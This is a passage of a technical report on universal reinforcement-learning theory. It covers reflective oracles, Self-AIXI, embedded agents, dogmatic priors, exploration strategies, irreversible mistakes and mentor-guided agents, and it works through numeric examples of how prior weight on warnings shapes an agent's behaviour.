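Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary chose them because they have nothing better to assume. Joint AIXI's policy is not lower semicomputable, so the mixture still gives zero weight to the process that generates the full history, and no useful guarantee covers the actions the agent will actually take. The sequences that cause the failure are incomputable, and joint AIXI may never produce one. It is not known whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in ordinary environments.

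### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general, like the black box in Wei Dai's example. Adding an ordinary oracle doesn't solve the problem, because questions about programs that use it require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle.

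A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The permission to answer at random prevents a paradox. A theorem by Stephen Kleene implies that a program can refer to its own code. Somebody could therefore write a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

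| Oracle's chance of answering yes | Program's chance of outputting 1 | Answer that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | No |
| 70% | 30% | No |
| 50% | 50% | Either, at random |
| 0% | 100% | Yes |

The oracle can satisfy the rules only by answering with a fair coin flip. If the contrary program used a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 per cent of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle gives consistent answers to all such queries at once.

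A program can find any of these probabilities by repeatedly halving an interval. It queries whether the probability exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty queries narrow the interval to about one millionth. A random answer can occur only when the queried value exactly equals the probability, and the search still converges to that value.

The oracle also assigns a definite probability distribution to the output of a program that may never produce any. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle may assign 1 any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, and it assigns the remaining probability to 0. A hypothesis under which the agent's inputs end therefore becomes one under which they continue in some arbitrary way. A designer who wants the agent to consider its own destruction would have to represent it differently, perhaps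 as a special percept that repeats for ever.

Wyeth and colleagues start from the list of all programs that can use the oracle and prove that this class contains a policy that dominates every policy in it. The program for this policy needs its own earlier probabilities, which it gets by querying the oracle about its own code, without running itself.

The remaining step is to get the agent's best response into the class. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so a program with the oracle can estimate the expected value $V$ of each action as closely as it likes. To compare actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with values between 0 and 1, it describes an auxiliary program that outputs $\alpha$ with probability

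$$\frac12\bigl(1+V(\alpha)-V(\beta)\bigr),$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. If the values are 0.70 and 0.60, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle must answer yes, so the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is equally good. A single query settles the comparison that an ordinary program might never finish. The agent's policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and such programs are what its class contains.

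This also stops the loop in matching pennies. When very impatient players with these beliefs play the game repeatedly, their play approaches the equilibrium in which each shows heads half the time. The results for several players require them all to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, but they consider it sensible for a single agent to use one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

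Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate their answers ever more closely, although it can't compute how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this gives the reflective version of AIXI a better computability result than anyone has proved for AIXI itself.

### Self-AIXI

The reflective class gives an agent's policy a positive weight, but an agent that plans every future action itself has little use for a self-model. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that depends on one. Their Self-AIXI has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a separate mixture over policies,

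$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history and $\omega$ gives the weight of each policy. The agent's self-hypotheses are the policies $\pi$, and it updates their weights by watching its own actions.

Self-AIXI looks one step ahead instead of searching through long plans. For each possible next action, it estimates the reward from taking that action and then behaving as its self-model $\zeta$ predicts, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. This choice is at least as good as what the self-model predicted. As the agent keeps making such improvements, the self-model's predictions come to include them, so looking one step ahead gradually becomes like looking two steps ahead, then more. In an experiment with approximate versions, Self-AIXI outperformed AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

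The self-model converges to the agent's real policy if that policy is in the class. Catt and colleagues suggest adding the policy to the mixture with a favoured share of the prior weight. This works for the environment mixture $\xi$, because mixing $\xi$ with itself leaves it unchanged. For policies, it can start the same loop as in matching pennies, since a new self-model may produce a new policy. Catt and colleagues left the choice of class to later work. Wyeth and colleagues showed that a class built with reflective oracles contains Self-AIXI's own policy, as did *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

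Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, but the proof needs a further assumption about how far the self-model's plans fall short of the best possible plans. The shortfall after an action the agent avoids must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall after the action it takes, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, it may be only about 1 per cent larger.

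The following example was derived for this report and does not come from the paper. Each morning an agent can start a project, which loses it 1 point, and each evening it can finish any project it has started and gain 10 points. Its two self-hypotheses differ only in what the agent does after starting. "I would abandon it" has a weight of 95 per cent and "I would finish it" has 5 per cent. By the agent's estimate, starting is worth $0.05\times10-1=-0.5$ points, so it never starts. If it did start, it would compare 10 points with nothing in the evening and finish. Because it never has a project to finish, it never gets evidence about which hypothesis is true, and the odds stay at 19 to 1. If the designer had given "I would finish it" more than 10 per cent, the agent would have started, and a single evening would have refuted the other hypothesis.

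AIXI would not make this mistake, because it works out its own evening choice instead of predicting it. Catt and colleagues conjectured that their assumption holds except in some exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproved this for Solomonoff priors. For any fixed number of planning steps, the agent never converges to the best response in some computable environment with some universal reference machine, even though the truth is in its hypothesis class. A biased choice of machine is enough to cause this failure. An agent that plans further and further ahead as time passes avoids it.

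### The agent as part of its world

Self-AIXI's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, so it learns about its policy only from its actions and about the environment only from its percepts. If the environment contained an exact copy of the agent, the agent could not use its own choices to predict the copy's.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the joint mixture with a hypothesis class large enough to contain the agent. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the self-hypothesis is part of a hypothesis about the world. Unlike in joint AIXI, the universe that results from putting the agent into a computable environment is in the class and has positive weight. The agent's predictions of both its percepts and its own actions therefore converge to the true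 probabilities.

The paper builds the class in two ways, one with reflective oracles and one with a new oracle that answers queries about the agent's own mixture. The new oracle leaves unassigned the probability of programs that stop, which the paper interprets as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. This oracle therefore suits a designer who wants to add weight to the hypothesis "my inputs will end". Such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, including privileged ones. But all agents that use the same oracle must share one prior, and each agent can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can only approximate the best plan.

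When agents can reason about copies of themselves, a favoured share can settle their behaviour for good. The paper gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Two identical agents play it repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives a share $\alpha$ of its prior to "the other player's move copies mine" and the rest to a mixture of ordinary opponents. Let $m$ be the probability that such an opponent defects for ever against a defector. The agents end up cooperating if

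$$\alpha>\frac{m}{1+m},$$

and they defect for ever if $\alpha$ is below this threshold.

The copying hypothesis predicts every round of mutual defection perfectly, so the odds in its favour rise towards $\alpha/((1-\alpha)m)$. The threshold is the value of $\alpha$ at which this limit equals 1, which is one sixth when $m=0.2$. For the same $m$, the odds stay below 5 to 9 if $\alpha$ is 10 per cent. If $\alpha$ is 20 per cent, the odds rise towards 5 to 4, and both agents switch to cooperating before the odds get that high. The copying hypothesis is false, since neither player's move causes the other's, but nothing the agents observe after the switch is evidence against it. An agent that models itself as part of the world can reach the same behaviour through the true hypothesis that the other player runs the same program.

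### What extra weight on the agent's own policy buys

Once the agent's policy is in its hypothesis class, the designer can give that policy extra weight by any of the usual methods. However, the policy depends on the agent's prior, and so does the universe containing both the policy and the environment, though the environment itself does not. Adding weight to the agent's current policy may therefore cause the agent to follow a different one.

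A short derivation using the tools of Wyeth and colleagues closes this gap for Self-AIXI. A program can refer to its own code, give itself a favoured share $q$ in the self-model, obtain its own future action probabilities from the oracle, and then choose as Self-AIXI does. The program then favours the policy it actually follows. In the project example, that policy finishes whatever it starts. A share of 10 per cent raises the predicted chance of finishing from 5 to 14.5 per cent, enough to make the agent start.

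The limit on total prediction error applies to predictions of the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the real policy $\pi$ has weight $\omega(\pi)$, the expected sum of the squared Hellinger distances $h_t$ is at most $\ln\frac{1}{\omega(\pi)}$.

If the policy takes 5,000 bits to describe, the expected number of badly predicted actions, those with $h_t\ge0.01$, is at most about 347,000 without extra weight. A favoured share of 0.9 lowers this limit to about 11.

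Now suppose engineers later alter the agent, and 100 further bits are enough to specify what they changed and when. The true hypothesis was always "this policy until the change, then the altered one", and it made the same predictions as the favoured policy until the change. The next table, derived from the regret bound, gives the greatest losses in bits, up to small constants, if the agent has identified its policy before the change.

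| Prior | Before the change | After the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |
| 0.9 on the exact policy | 0.2 | 5,103 | 5,103 |
| 0.9 divided between the policy and altered versions of it | 1 | 100 | 101 |

If the designer favours only the exact policy, the alteration brings back nearly all the loss that the extra weight had avoided. The total loss is about 3 bits higher than with no extra weight, which is the usual increase for a 0.9 share. For an agent that acts once per second, the limit on how many of its own actions it predicts badly after the change is about four days' worth, compared with less than two hours' worth under the other two priors.

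In the last row, the exact policy gets half of the favoured share and altered versions get the other half, with a version's weight halving for each extra bit in its description. A designer can get a similar effect by supplying the agent's source code as background knowledge, because a modified program then has a short description. If engineers expect to repair or upgrade an agent, its prior should therefore favour the current policy and close variants of it.

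### Damage, upgrades and limited computing power

None of these constructions gives a worked-out account of damage to the agent's hardware, so the following is an inference from their definitions. Suppose the agent gives 99 per cent of its belief to "after a blow to my processor, I will act at random". The version in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that plans every future action ignores this hypothesis, because its planning replaces the self-model's predictions with the best actions it can find. It therefore assumes that it will act well after the blow. Giving the self-hypothesis more weight cannot correct this mistake, since the planning calculation doesn't use the self-model.

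Self-AIXI and the other agents that plan only a few steps do use it. If acting well earns 1 point per step and acting at random earns 0.2, such an agent expects to lose 0.8 points on every step after the blow, so it has a reason to avoid the blow. Extra weight on a warning about damage can therefore change these agents' behaviour before any damage occurs. But the theorems about Self-AIXI assume that it chooses all its actions by its own rule, so they no longer apply once a blow has changed how it acts.

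Upgrades are also a problem, because these agents have unlimited computing power by definition and a faster processor is worth nothing to them. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of reflective AIXI and say it is unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system builds a better one. Limit-computability doesn't remove the difficulty, because a real machine has to act before its approximation has settled, and the proofs that the agent's best response belongs to its own class don't cover those early actions.

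Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest towards including the hardware. In their most extreme model, from 2012, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world, so the world can overwrite the agent like any other data. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of an agent inside its environment, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

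## When the agent's actions decide which hypotheses are tested

A passive predictor sees the next observation whatever it believes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its prior influences which evidence it gets. In passive prediction, evidence can correct the prior as long as the favoured hypotheses hold less than all of the prior weight, while for an agent, a share of little more than one third can be enough to make a mistake permanent.

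### What AIXI learns from its own actions

AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it gives later rewards less weight so that their sum stays finite. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$, is the expected discounted reward from then on:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf E_\nu^\pi\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\ \Big|\ h\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\gamma_k$ is its discount weight, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ on. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.6 is as good as a steady reward of 0.6 per step. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses its mixture $\xi$ and takes the action

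$$a_t=\arg\max_a V_\xi^*(ha),$$

where $V_\xi^*$ is the value of the best available policy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the precise sense in which this rule is optimal: no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the prior's weights. An agent with a bad prior is therefore still optimal by the standard of that prior.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the left one pays 0.6 every time. Under one hypothesis the right button pays 0.9, and under another it pays nothing. Both hypotheses give the same probability to whatever follows a press of the left button, so only pressing the right button can change their odds.

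Leike proves a general result about what such an agent does learn. If the true environment $\mu$ has positive prior weight and the agent follows $\pi$, then

$$V_\xi^\pi(h)-V_\mu^\pi(h)\to 0$$

with probability one. The proof uses dominance and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, as in passive prediction. Theorists call this on-policy learning, because it covers only the policy that generates the data. An agent can know exactly what it earns and remain wrong forever about what it could earn.

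### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed how badly this can go by constructing a hostile environment $\rho$ for any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press the left button". While every action agrees with $\pi$, $\rho$ gives each percept the same probability as the universal mixture $\xi$. After the first action that departs from $\pi$, the reward is zero at every later step, which they call hell.

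A program can approximate $\rho$ from below, because it can approximate $\xi$ and can check each action against $\pi$. By the mixing lemma, adding $\rho$ to $\xi$ therefore produces another universal mixture. In the notation of Leike's thesis, the new prior is

$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho,$$

with a small positive number $\varepsilon$. This is the dogmatic prior.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\rho(h)=\xi(h)$ for every history $h$, so the data give no evidence for one over the other, and the posterior weight of $\rho$ stays at its initial value of exactly $1-\varepsilon$.

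The agent now compares $\pi$'s next action, $\alpha$, with some other action, $\beta$. Both parts of the mixture agree about what happens if it keeps following $\pi$, so $\alpha$ is worth at least $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. If it takes $\beta$, the hostile part gives it nothing. The other part has a weight of only $\varepsilon$ and can promise at most 1. Therefore

$$V^*_{\xi'}(h\alpha)\ \ge\ V^\pi_\xi(h)\quad\text{and}\quad V^*_{\xi'}(h\beta)\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

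The agent takes $\pi$'s action whenever $V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it follows $\pi$, whatever policy that is, as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum.

For a passive predictor this would be a mild prior. A share of 0.99 adds at most 6.6 bits to its cumulative log loss, and the machine that produces the prior can simulate the original one after reading seven bits. The agent following $\pi$ doesn't incur even this extra loss, because $\xi'$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions on every history it encounters.

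Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. A dogmatic prior can keep the agent following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns 1/3 on average, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward does not get stuck this way. On a deterministic sequence, it learns which of the policy's guesses will be wrong. At those steps it expects almost no reward from following the policy, so it has almost nothing to lose by deviating, even if that leads to hell.

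The prior can also determine how intelligent an agent is measured to be. Legg–Hutter intelligence is a policy's average value over all environments, weighted by a chosen universal prior. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is computed under a different prior. Under some universal priors, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

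Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, makes an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps indifferent between all its actions. Suppose that every action is a bit. The reference machine reads $m$ extra random bits and uses them to decide which of the agent's first $m$ actions to reverse before passing them to the environment program. The program then receives random bits whatever the agent does, so no policy is better than any other. Undoing this effect takes $m$ bits, and the construction stops working if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer assumed.

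Leike adds an example that needs no extra bits. AIXItl runs only programs formally proved never to overstate their own expected reward. Leike describes a machine that behaves exactly like the ordinary one, though the proof system cannot verify that it does. AIXItl then finds no program it is allowed to run. The length of the translation program between two machines limits the difference in their predictions but not the harm to an agent.

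### How large a share blocks learning

The hostile environment in the dogmatic prior has nearly all the weight. The smallest share that would be enough follows from a short derivation based on the same proof, although neither Leike nor Leike and Hutter state it. Give $\rho$ a favoured share $q$:

$$\xi'=(1-q)\,\xi+q\,\rho.$$

The posterior weight of $\rho$ stays at $q$ while the agent follows $\pi$. Following $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ as before, and departing is worth at most $1-q$ times what the original mixture expects from it. The agent therefore never departs if, at every step,

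$$V_\xi^\pi(h)\ >\ (1-q)\max_{\beta\neq\pi(h)}V_\xi^*(h\beta).$$

Suppose that, under the original mixture, $\pi$ has value 0.6 and the best alternative has value 0.9. The condition is $0.6>0.9(1-q)$, or $q>\frac13$. If $q$ is below one third, departing from $\pi$ is worth more than following it forever, so the agent eventually departs. If the hostile hypothesis is false, the first positive reward after the departure refutes it.

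| Favoured share $q$ | Greatest extra loss for a passive predictor, in bits | Expected value of departing | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.72 | Eventually departs |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.63 | Eventually departs |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.54 | Never departs |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.09 | Never departs |

Raising the favoured hypotheses' share of the prior from 0.3 to 0.4 adds less than a quarter of a bit to the upper bound on a passive predictor's loss. But an agent that chooses its actions and favours a false hypothesis loses 0.3 points at every later step, or 300,000 points over a million steps. The agent never sees the evidence that would correct a passive predictor, because it avoids the action that would produce it.

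Experience keeps correcting the estimate of 0.6 because the agent is following $\pi$, but the 0.9 is a guess about an alternative it has never tried. If the original mixture had valued that alternative at 0.5, the agent would stay with $\pi$ even without a favoured hypothesis.

The lock can also end if the agent's circumstances get worse. With $q=0.5$, leaving is worth 0.45, so an agent that has been earning 0.6 stays, but it leaves if its expected earnings fall to 0.4. A designer who wants an agent to question a warning only when it is doing badly could use an intermediate share.

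The threshold depends on how bad the predicted outcome is. If the favoured hypothesis predicts that a departure will permanently reduce the agent's reward to 0.3 instead of zero, the critical share rises from one third to one half.

It also depends on whether the agent could recover. Suppose the favoured hypothesis threatens $L$ steps without reward, followed by a return to the old 0.6, and the agent multiplies the weight of each later reward by $\gamma$. Departing is then worth $0.9(1-q)+0.6\,q\,\gamma^L$, which gives these thresholds:

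| Threatened loss of reward | Discount factor $\gamma$ | Share above which the agent never tests the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Any | 0.33 |
| 100 steps | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 100 steps | 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| 100 steps | 0.999999 | 0.9998 |

To a patient agent, a temporary loss is small compared with the value of the information gained, so the threshold approaches one, as in passive prediction. If the loss is permanent, patience does not change the threshold.

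Leike discusses a general result of Hutter's that fits this pattern, for environments with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If an agent considers only such environments and its planning horizon grows without limit, it learns to act optimally from any prior that gives each of them positive weight. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can lock the agent into a suboptimal policy even in these environments.

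### "Changing this component destroys me"

A self-hypothesis can have the same structure as the hostile environment. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step with its present hardware, and its expected reward under the original mixture is 0.9 per step if it replaces a certain component. The designer then gives a share $q$ of the prior to the hypothesis "changing this component destroys me". Here the policy $\pi$ is to leave the component alone. The anvil example works the same way if the agent has some reason to investigate the anvil.

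| | If the warning is true | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ above 1/3: the agent leaves the component alone | 0.6 per step | 0.6 per step, when it could have had 0.9 |
| $q$ below 1/3: the agent changes the component | Nothing after the change | 0.9 per step after the change |

With the larger share, the agent never tests the warning, just as it never tested the harmless door it believed to be deadly. An engineer therefore can't tell from its logs whether the warning is true. The extra weight protects the agent if the designer was right, but the agent loses a third of its possible reward if the designer was wrong.

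The best share again depends on the designer's own credence $p$ in the warning. The designer values changing the component at $0.9(1-p)$, so the agent should leave it alone if $p$ exceeds one third. Setting $q=p$ makes the agent decide as the designer would.

In prediction, the exact share mattered little, but here a small error that puts $q$ on the wrong side of one third can cause a large loss. A designer with a credence of 0.2 who sets $q$ at 0.4 gets an agent that earns 0.6, although changing the component had an expected value of 0.72. A designer with a credence of 0.5 who sets $q$ at 0.3 gets an agent that will try the change, with an even chance of being destroyed.

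### Agents that stop exploring by themselves

An ordinary simplicity prior doesn't solve the problem. Hutter conjectured that AIXI is asymptotically optimal in a weak sense, meaning that the average gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that Laurent Orseau disproved this for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. The key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

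Leike's version of the proof uses an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploratory action leads down a path with no reward. The path is so long that an agent entering it can expect almost no reward within its planning horizon. If AIXI never stopped entering the path, then by on-policy learning its estimate of its own value at those moments would approach zero. But the true environment keeps at least its prior weight $w$, and the safe action gives 1/2 there, so the estimate can never fall below $w/2$. AIXI must therefore eventually stop entering the path.

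Another environment is identical up to that point, but from then on the path leads to a permanent reward of 1. AIXI never finds this out, so its value stays 1/2 below the best possible forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI explores only when it expects the result to be useful, and naturally stops once it is certain enough.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a smaller example with exact numbers. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 always gives 0, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i=0,1,2,\ldots$. The discount factor is 0.9.

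Trying action 1 once at step 0 has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. The optimal agent therefore explores at some point. Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The weight of the hypothesis that action 1 never gives a reward rises to 102/103, and another attempt is now worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to give rewards at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

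Extra weight on "action 1 never pays" can prevent even one attempt. This too is derived from the example and is not a result in the paper. A failed attempt loses 0.05 in value and a successful one gains 0.5, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 1 in 11. With a favoured share $q$, that chance stays below $(1-q)/2$ but approaches it over time. If $q$ is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent, the agent never tries action 1, even though the worst outcome under any hypothesis here is one wasted step.

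In the passive case, a family of hypotheses about a change at an unknown date only delayed the discovery of the truth. In this example, the agent won't notice the change even if it happens.

### Forcing the agent to explore

Several variants of AIXI explore more than the expected reward justifies. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) surveys them and lists Thompson sampling, information-seeking, bursts of exploration and optimism. Their aim is asymptotic optimality: in every environment $\mu$ of a large class, on the agent's own history,

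$$V_\mu^*(h)-V_\mu^\pi(h)\to 0.$$

The strong form requires this with probability one. Weaker forms require it only for the average over time, or for the expected gap.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, picks one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights. The agent acts as if that hypothesis were true for one effective horizon, a period long enough to include nearly all the reward it cares about, and then picks again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap goes to zero in every environment with positive prior weight. If a false hypothesis predicts more reward than the true one, the agent eventually acts on it and finds that the predicted reward doesn't arrive.

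In the component example, suppose every hypothesis except the warning favours the change. If the warning's share is $q$, the agent makes the change with probability $1-q$ at each draw. It waits about ten draws on average when the share is 0.9 and about a thousand when it is 0.999, so the extra weight delays the test but no longer prevents it.

The delay depends on how the designer writes the mixture. Leike points out that the universal mixture is itself one of the hypotheses and can have a weight close to one. If it does, the agent draws it nearly every time and behaves like AIXI for most of its lifetime.

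Thompson sampling can also waste effort. In another of Leike's examples, one lever is known to give a reward of slightly less than 1. Of $n$ other levers, exactly one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. A moderately impatient Bayesian agent pulls the lever it knows, but Thompson sampling tries about $n/2$ levers before finding the best one.

A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and chooses the actions from which it expects to learn most. Information-seeking versions measure this by how much they expect their posterior weights to change. According to Leike, these versions learn the value even of policies they don't follow. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines this approach with AIXI. It explores whenever the expected information exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and otherwise pursues reward. It achieves the time-averaged form of optimality if its planning horizon grows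 more slowly than its age. Cohen and colleagues report that a later agent, Inq, achieves the strong form under ordinary geometric discounting.

Extra weight on a warning makes testing it less informative, because the agent is more certain of the result. If the test settles the question, the agent expects to gain about 0.47 bits when the warning has 0.9 of the weight, and about 0.011 bits when it has 0.999. BayesExp's threshold eventually falls below both figures, so it runs the test either way, but later when the weight is 0.999.

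Optimistic agents plan with the hypothesis that predicts the most reward among those the data haven't ruled out. As long as such a hypothesis remains, one that predicts a bad outcome has no influence on the agent, however much weight it has. Cohen and colleagues note that the guarantee for optimism covers a more restricted set of environments.

The simplest method is to take a random action now and then. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, add random actions to Self-AIXI and to a new agent, AIQI, which predicts its future reward without modelling its environment. They prove that the gap eventually stays below any chosen tolerance if the agent's hypotheses contain a grain of truth. Their proof doesn't need the special assumption that Catt and colleagues made for Self-AIXI. In the project example, a random action would sooner or later start a project, and the agent would then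 see itself finish it.

These guarantees are for ideal agents. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, even when all of them are deterministic.

### Irreversible mistakes

Forced exploration corrects a false warning about the component. If the warning is true, it destroys the agent.

No exploration rule can test whether the warning is false without risking the agent's destruction if it is true. Until the agent first changes the component, its percepts have the same probabilities in both cases, so its chance of ever making the change must also be the same. The probability that a rule exposes a false warning therefore equals the probability that it destroys the agent when the warning is true.

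Kim and Lee's theorem for AIQI guarantees a gap of at most 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.99, only if the agent takes at most one random action in 10,000 steps. At that maximum rate, an agent with two possible actions, one of them fatal, would randomly choose the fatal one once in 20,000 steps on average. If it acted once per second, it would last less than six hours on average. A Thompson-sampling agent that draws one hypothesis a day, with a share of 0.999999 on the true warning, would last about 2,700 years on average.

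Cohen and colleagues proved a general version. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and its true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward for ever, then with probability one the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that after some time the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity with at least some fixed chance of destroying itself. They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

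The proof shows that such an agent can never permanently stop trying any course of action. If it stopped after $n$ attempts, there would be a computable environment that matches the real one exactly until attempt $n+1$ and then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent would have the same experience in that environment, so it would never make the next attempt and would miss the reward, which contradicts its optimality. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent chance of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000.

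An agent that is destroyed can still be asymptotically optimal. The definition compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, and once no action can earn any reward, every policy is equally good. Leike states the dilemma in a sentence that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

Leike and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for Thompson sampling, that the total reward the agent loses grows more slowly than the time that passes. This requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that the discounting is well behaved. Without the assumption of recovery, no agent can have such a guarantee. Suppose one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to none, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever door an agent prefers, there is an environment in which that door leads to no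 reward.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable in a dangerous world. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. The child thought it unlikely and never tried, but worried that this might mean missing a great deal. A designer who gives extra weight to a warning about an irreversible action makes the same choice for the agent, because the weight is meant to keep the agent from trying the action and learning whether the warning is true.

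### Evidence from other agents and copies

Another policy may be able to supply evidence that the agent's own actions do not. Leike discusses a theorem of Hutter's that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally on a history generated by another policy, if that policy explores enough for good behaviour to be learnable. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property, because it learns how much reward followed each action when the other policy was in control, which may be less than AIQI could earn if it were in control.

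An engineer could override the agent's output and make the change to the component, and can save a copy of the agent first. If the agent records the change as its own action and then receives a positive reward, the warning's weight falls to zero, whatever its share below one, because the warning assigned that reward zero probability. The mixture also contains hypotheses that predict no punishment for one change and punishment for the next, but the designer hasn't given these any extra weight.

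Cohen and colleagues built this idea into an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that in the long run Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of deferring goes to zero. Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents in a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor.

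Mentee is not guaranteed the best possible reward. If the mentor also believes the warning and never touches the component, Mentee gets no evidence about whether the warning is true. Kosoy has a stronger result for simpler environments, which have finitely many states and let the agent see the complete state. The agent takes an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total loss is finite.

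As with falling anvils, watching another machine helps the agent only if its hypotheses link what happens to that machine with what would happen to the agent itself. The hostile environment in the dogmatic prior agrees with $\xi$ about everything the agent observes while it follows $\pi$, including what happens to other machines. The agent could therefore watch a thousand copies of itself change the component safely, and its odds between the hostile environment and $\xi$ would stay the same.

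Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.8 to "the change destroys every machine of my type", 0.1 to "the change destroys only me" and 0.1 to "the change is harmless". A copy of the agent makes the change and survives. This refutes the general warning and leaves the other two hypotheses with a weight of 0.5 each. The personal warning is still above the threshold of one third, so the agent leaves the component alone. If the designer had instead given 0.87 to the general warning and 0.03 to the personal one, the personal warning would have risen to only 0.23 and the agent would make the change. A designer who wants evidence from copies to count should therefore put the extra weight on general claims about a type of machine, and very little on claims that single out this particular machine.

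If copies of an AIXI-style agent share the same prior and each gives the warning a share above the threshold, none of them changes the component, so none can learn from another's result. With Thompson sampling, some copies may make the change, because each makes its own random draw. If there are 1,000 copies and the general warning has a share of 0.999, on average one copy makes the change in the first round, and the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If the warning is true, the rest can learn from the loss. Cohen and colleagues mention that under some theories of personal identity, an agent whose copy continues elsewhere hasn't really been destroyed.

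This works only if one copy's mistake leaves the others intact. If the warning concerns something all the copies depend on, such as their power supply or the network connecting them, a single test puts them all at risk.
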